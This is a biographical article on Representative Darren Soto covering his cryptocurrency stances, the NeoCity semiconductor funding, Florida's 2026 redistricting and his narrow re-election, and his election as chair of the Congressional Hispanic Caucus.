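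### Blockchain and cryptocurrency

Soto has taken clearer positions on cryptocurrency. He became a co-chair of the Congressional Blockchain Caucus, which promotes the technology in the House, and in December 2018 he joined Davidson in sponsoring the Token Taxonomy Act. The bill would have exempted certain digital tokens from securities laws, so companies issuing them could have avoided much of the Securities and Exchange Commission's (SEC) oversight. It would have done far more for the industry than the similarly named Digital Taxonomy Act, the source of the token title in the Consumer Safety Technology Act, which only calls for FTC reports.

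In the 2021 debate, Soto also acknowledged that cryptocurrency could do harm, citing price swings, tax evasion and the ransom payment in the attack on the Colonial Pipeline, a major US fuel line, as reasons for Congress to act early. His long-term goal was a Blockchain Center of Excellence in the Commerce Department. He expected cryptocurrency to save small businesses money on currency exchange and to help people who send money to family abroad.

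His most controversial step came in March 2022, when he and seven other House members, four Republicans and three Democrats, wrote to SEC chair Gary Gensler to question the agency's requests for information from cryptocurrency and blockchain companies. The Paperwork Reduction Act generally requires a federal agency to get approval before asking ten or more people or companies the same questions, but exempts investigations of particular parties. The signers suspected that the SEC was using its enforcement staff to survey an industry without following the act. Tom Emmer, the Minnesota Republican who led the letter, said companies had told him that the supposedly voluntary requests were a heavy burden and were stifling innovation.

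The letter looked much worse after the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed that November. The American Prospect, a liberal magazine, reported that FTX was one of the companies the SEC had been questioning, and that five of the eight signers had received donations from FTX employees. The donations do not show that money prompted the letter, and the count alone does not show whether Soto was one of the five. The procedural complaint could also have been right even though FTX turned out to be a fraud. But whatever their motives, the signers had pressed a regulator to ask fewer questions of an industry that badly needed them. Emmer blamed the collapse on FTX's founder and Gensler rather than on cryptocurrency itself.

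### NeoCity and chip manufacturing

NeoCity, the Osceola County technology site, is Soto's longest-running technology project. In 2016 he won state money for the chip and sensor plant there, after a veto the previous year. The plant gave the county a starting point when the federal government began spending heavily on American chip manufacturing.

The main federal awards came from competitive programmes. In September 2022 the Commerce Department's Economic Development Administration awarded about $50.8 million from American Rescue Plan funds for a semiconductor cluster around the site. In January 2024 the National Science Foundation chose a Central Florida semiconductor project for $15 million over two years, with up to $160 million possible over ten. Florida Daily also mentioned a five-year Defense Department award to Osceola County under its Cornerstone programme, which supports defence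 manufacturing.

The $162 million and $289 million that Soto's office reports warrant some caution because both are far larger than what the Economic Development Administration awarded or the National Science Foundation initially committed. The foundation's ten-year figure is a ceiling, and the project has to perform well to get later payments.

Soto voted for the laws behind the first two awards, the American Rescue Plan and the CHIPS and Science Act, but agency reviewers chose the Florida projects over competitors from other states. His clearest individual contribution to NeoCity is therefore probably the earlier state money, which he won before most of Congress took much interest in where chips were made.

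## Redistricting, re-election and the Hispanic Caucus chair, 2026

Soto won his sixth term by 1,540 votes, in a district that Florida's Republican leaders had redrawn six months earlier. Four weeks later his colleagues elected him chair of the Congressional Hispanic Caucus.

### What the new map did to the 9th district

States normally redraw their congressional districts once a decade, after the census, but Florida did so again in 2026. Governor Ron DeSantis, a Republican, sent the legislature a new map on April 27. Lawmakers passed it two days later, and he signed it on May 4. Republicans held 20 of Florida's 28 House seats, and the new map gave them the advantage in 24.

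The old 9th was compact, covering all of Osceola County, the southern part of Orlando and a piece of Polk County. The new district keeps most of the Osceola territory but adds nearly all of Okeechobee, Glades, Highlands and Indian River counties, according to *U.S. Rep. Soto will run for reelection, even in new GOP-friendly district* (Stockbridge, 2026). Glades is more than 100 miles south of Kissimmee, and Indian River is on the Atlantic coast. Only 58% of the old district's population stayed in the new one, according to *Ron DeSantis carves up Puerto Rican voters and erases a Hispanic-Majority District*, in the newsletter mcimaps. Matt Isbell, the data analyst behind the newsletter, is a fierce critic of the map.

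The areas that left the district had large Hispanic populations, many of them Puerto Rican, and the areas that joined it were overwhelmingly white. Isbell counted five districts that now share the region's Hispanic community. The Washington Post counted four for the Puerto Ricans and South Americans around Kissimmee, according to AlterNet's *Florida Republicans rage against new GOP map*. The district's Hispanic share fell from 50% to 36% by Isbell's figures, given in *A redder congressional district turns out a packed field* (Waagmeester, 2026), and from nearly 52% to 39% in a CNN analysis carried by KRDO. The two estimates probably used different population data, but the drop is about the same size in both.

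The district's Partisan Voting Index, the Cook Political Report's measure of how far a district leans to one party compared with the country, moved from D+4 to R+8. Waagmeester reported that this was the largest shift of any Florida district. The index measures vote share, and each point one party gains is one the other loses, so a 12-point shift changes the gap between the candidates by about 24 points. The shift is similar in the 2024 presidential vote, in which Kamala Harris carried the old district by about 3.5 points and Donald Trump would have carried the new one by about 18.

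### Arguments over the map

The governor's general counsel, David Axelman, made the official case in a letter to lawmakers. He argued that the state constitution's Fair Districts amendments force the legislature to consider race, and that the US Constitution forbids this. Axios' *DeSantis unveils gerrymandered Florida map as redistricting war rages* (2026) noted that 63% of voters had approved the amendments in 2010. Axelman wrote that voters had approved them as a package, so if the racial provisions fell, the rest should too. That would include the ban on drawing districts to help a party, which Soto had invoked in 2014 when he led the Democrats' alternative map.

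Axelman also cited population. The Census Bureau estimated that the 2020 census had missed more than 760,000 Floridians. The state had since gained almost two million people, many of them on the outskirts of Tampa and Orlando.

These arguments don't explain the new 9th district well. An undercount may have deprived Florida of a seat, but redrawing the existing 28 doesn't restore it. The new map used 2020 census data, so it could not properly balance the districts for later growth. The racial problems Axelman described in detail were mostly in South Florida. He explained changes elsewhere by saying that redrawing one region affects the others. That is true, but it leaves a mapmaker many ways to redraw Osceola County.

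*Plaintiffs' Supplemental Brief* (Warren and colleagues, 2026), a filing in a separate case about the previous map, gives more direct evidence of what guided those choices. It quotes Jason Poreda, who drew the new map alone in about two weeks, telling senators that he had used partisan data. Mohammad Jazil, a lawyer for the governor, told them that partisan intent was allowed because the ban no longer applied. He agreed that this theory depended on a favourable US Supreme Court ruling in a Louisiana case and on acceptance of the argument that the amendments must be upheld or struck down together. Even the map's Senate sponsor, Don Gaetz, said the remaining Fair Districts rules should stand. If the argument about the amendments is right, a partisan map is legal in Florida, but that is not a reason to want one, though supporters could fairly point out that both parties had recently redrawn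 maps for advantage in other states.

Soto objected that the map split up Central Florida. "DeSantis declared war against Florida's 1.3M Puerto Ricans," he wrote in a post quoted by the Washington Examiner's *The four Democrats at risk under DeSantis's new congressional maps*. Some Hispanic Republicans also denounced the division of the community. The map left intact three Hispanic-majority seats in South Florida, all held by Republicans. The Miami Herald reported that it eliminated one such seat, the only one held by a Democrat. That pattern fits a partisan motive at least as well as a racial one, since Hispanic voters in the two regions had elected members of different parties.

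The US Supreme Court decided the Louisiana case, *Louisiana v. Callais*, on April 29, the day the map passed, and made it much harder to bring claims of racial vote dilution under the Voting Rights Act. Opponents of the map filed three suits in state court within a day of DeSantis's signature. The trial judge, Hawkes, refused to block the map. He called possible partisan intent "the lesser of the two evils" compared with a possible equal protection violation, according to Ocala Gazette's *Court keeps new districts in place ahead of midterms*. On June 10 the Florida Supreme Court declined to step in, citing a lack of jurisdiction, and did not rule on whether the map broke the Fair Districts rules, according to NTD's *Florida Supreme Court Rejects Effort to Block 2026 Republican Congressional Map* (2026). Candidates had to file that Friday, so the new lines would apply in November whatever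 courts later decided.

### Soto's decision to run

Soto confirmed on May 1 that he would run in the new 9th District. He told Stockbridge that Republicans had a five- or six-point advantage there and that the seat was "tough, but winnable". He expected to benefit from Trump's unpopularity, the usual midterm losses for the president's party, and votes from Democrats who had skipped recent elections. Democrats had also just won special elections for the state legislature in districts that Trump had carried.

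Forecasters were less hopeful. Cook and Sabato's Crystal Ball, a University of Virginia publication, both changed their ratings of the seat from solidly Democratic to likely Republican. The Crystal Ball's managing editor, Kyle Kondik, said even that rating gave Soto some credit for being the incumbent, according to the Miami Herald's *Democrats to pump resources into keeping Rep. Darren Soto's imperiled Orlando-area seat*. In May, the House Democrats' campaign committee still added him to Frontline, its programme for vulnerable incumbents, but would not say how much it planned to spend. Soto had raised $1.2 million by then and had no primary opponent.

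In September he voted for a House resolution denouncing socialism and the Democratic Socialists of America. The vote would have been easy to defend in the counties just added to his district.

### A Republican primary decided in the new counties

Seven Republicans ran. Thomas Chalifoux, who had lost to Soto in 2024, looked like the favourite and had $2.7 million on hand at the end of June, much of it his own money. Dan Green, a former Pentagon official from Vero Beach in Indian River County, had about $879,000 and had also largely funded himself. Ben Butler, a cattle farmer from Okeechobee, had much less.

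Green won on August 18 with 25.4% of the vote, 587 votes ahead of Butler. The race was close enough that the Associated Press waited until August 20 to project a winner, according to CBS News' *Dan Green wins crowded GOP primary in Florida's 9th District* (2026). The official county returns, in Florida Division of Elections' *2026 Primary Election* (2026), add up as follows:

| Candidate | Four added counties | Osceola, Orange and Polk | Total |
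| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Dan Green | 10,824 | 3,924 | 14,748 |
| Ben Butler | 11,372 | 2,789 | 14,161 |
| Thomas Chalifoux | 5,541 | 6,261 | 11,802 |
| Jorge Martinez | 7,146 | 4,178 | 11,324 |
| Three others | 3,243 | 2,824 | 6,067 |

Almost two-thirds of the Republican votes came from the four added counties, and more than half of Green's votes came from Indian River alone. Chalifoux won Osceola and Orange, where he had been on the ballot two years earlier, and Green finished third in both. So the new map helped give Republicans a nominee who was not well established in the part of the district where voters knew Soto best. It is hard to say whether Chalifoux would have done better in November, since he had already lost to Soto once in that area.

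### Why there was no recount

Soto beat Green by 143,354 votes to 141,814, or 50.27% to 49.73%. Florida requires a machine recount when unofficial results show a candidate trailing by half a percentage point or less, according to FOX 35 Orlando's *Close Florida congressional races could trigger automatic recounts; no runoffs required* (2026). Soto's lead was 0.54 points, about 114 votes above that threshold.

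The test applies to the unofficial count, which can differ slightly from the final one. Stockbridge (2026) reported in *Rep. Soto, Elijah all but guaranteed as winners with final ballots tallied* that counties sent the state their updated unofficial totals on Saturday, November 7, and that these ruled out a recount. On November 9, Breckenridge (2026) put the lead at 0.6% in *District 9 lead Darren Soto talks on what comes next*. That figure may come from subtracting rounded percentages, 49.7 from 50.3. By November 11, WFTV's *Ryan Elijah and Darren Soto win local congressional races* (2026) was reporting the race as decided.

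### Did Puerto Rican voters decide it?

Osceola and Orange counties, which have large Puerto Rican populations, secured Soto's win, according to *That's what saved him* (Delgado, 2026), an article in the Puerto Rican newspaper El Nuevo Día. This is very plausible because the four added counties are mostly Republican, so Soto needed a big lead in the north of the district to offset them.

But any Democrat would have needed that lead to win this district, whichever voters supplied it. County totals combine Puerto Ricans with everyone else, so they cannot show how any one group voted or whether its turnout was unusually high. Precinct results matched with turnout records would be better evidence, and a good survey of Puerto Rican voters would be better still.

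A nearby election is evidence of a shift toward Democrats among Hispanic voters. In a March 2026 special election for a state House seat in northern Polk County, the Democrat won the heavily Hispanic precincts by 19 points, according to mcimaps. Harris had won them by only one point in 2024. However, special elections have low turnout, and many of those precincts were outside Soto's district.

The other races on the November ballot suggest a broader shift towards the Democrats. Trump would have won the new district by about 18 points in 2024. Two years later the Republican candidate for governor, Byron Donalds, carried it by about three, and Senator Ashley Moody, also a Republican, by about five. Most of the shift therefore had nothing to do with Soto personally. His estimate of a five- or six-point Republican advantage was also much closer to these margins than the 2024 result was.

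Soto ran three to six points ahead of his party's candidates for those offices, which was enough to win. In 2024, in the old district, he had run about nine points ahead of Harris. A smaller advantage makes sense when so many of the voters were new to him. The margin was 1,540 votes, so Puerto Rican turnout could easily have decided the race, but so could a modest number of ticket-splitters in Indian River or Highlands.

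### Chair of the Hispanic Caucus

The Congressional Hispanic Caucus elected Soto chair on December 1, 2026, for the Congress that begins in January. He had been its whip in the 2021–22 term, a job that included presenting the caucus's positions to leaders of both parties, according to Florida Daily, and its deputy chair under Adriano Espaillat of New York. Espaillat lost his primary in June, according to Axios' *Congressional Hispanic Caucus chair unseated by socialist challenger* (2026). Recent chairs have served a single two-year term, so the post would probably have come open anyway.

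The Congressional Hispanic Caucus will have 55 members, up from about 43 listed earlier in the current Congress. Its *Diversity and Inclusion* (2026) calls this the largest membership in the caucus's history, as it marks its 50th anniversary. The members are Democrats, including a few senators.

The chair works mostly through persuasion and publicity. In April 2026 Espaillat led a letter demanding that Immigration and Customs Enforcement stop detaining children, and he joined the chairs of two other caucuses in an appeal to congressional leaders that 53 members backed (Congressional Hispanic Caucus, *Media*, 2026). The chair can also negotiate for the group, which matters most when a vote is close. Espaillat took over in 2025 hoping to use the Republicans' very thin majority in this way (Office of Rep. Adriano Espaillat, *Immigration firebrand takes reins of the Hispanic Caucus*, 2025). When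 Democrats hold the House, the chair negotiates with the people who decide which bills reach the floor. When they are in the minority, the caucus has to find Republican votes or rely on public pressure. Under either party, the chair cannot schedule a bill, issue a subpoena or make members vote together.

Soto's record suggests that he will prioritize immigration and Puerto Rico. The caucus is fairly united on immigration, but Puerto Rico has divided it. In March 2021 Soto and Jenniffer González-Colón, a Republican and then the island's non-voting House delegate, introduced a bill to admit Puerto Rico as a state if its voters approved. Nydia Velázquez and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, New York Democrats of Puerto Rican descent, backed a rival bill that would have let a convention on the island consider other options too. A compromise passed the House in December 2022 but not the Senate. Soto will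 also have to work with the Democratic Party's left, some of whose members may remember his September vote on socialism.

Soto's committee seats for the next Congress have not been announced, as far as is known. The parties usually settle these around January, and his earlier appointments to Energy and Commerce came that month. Members rarely lose seats on major committees, so he will most likely keep his while holding the caucus post.
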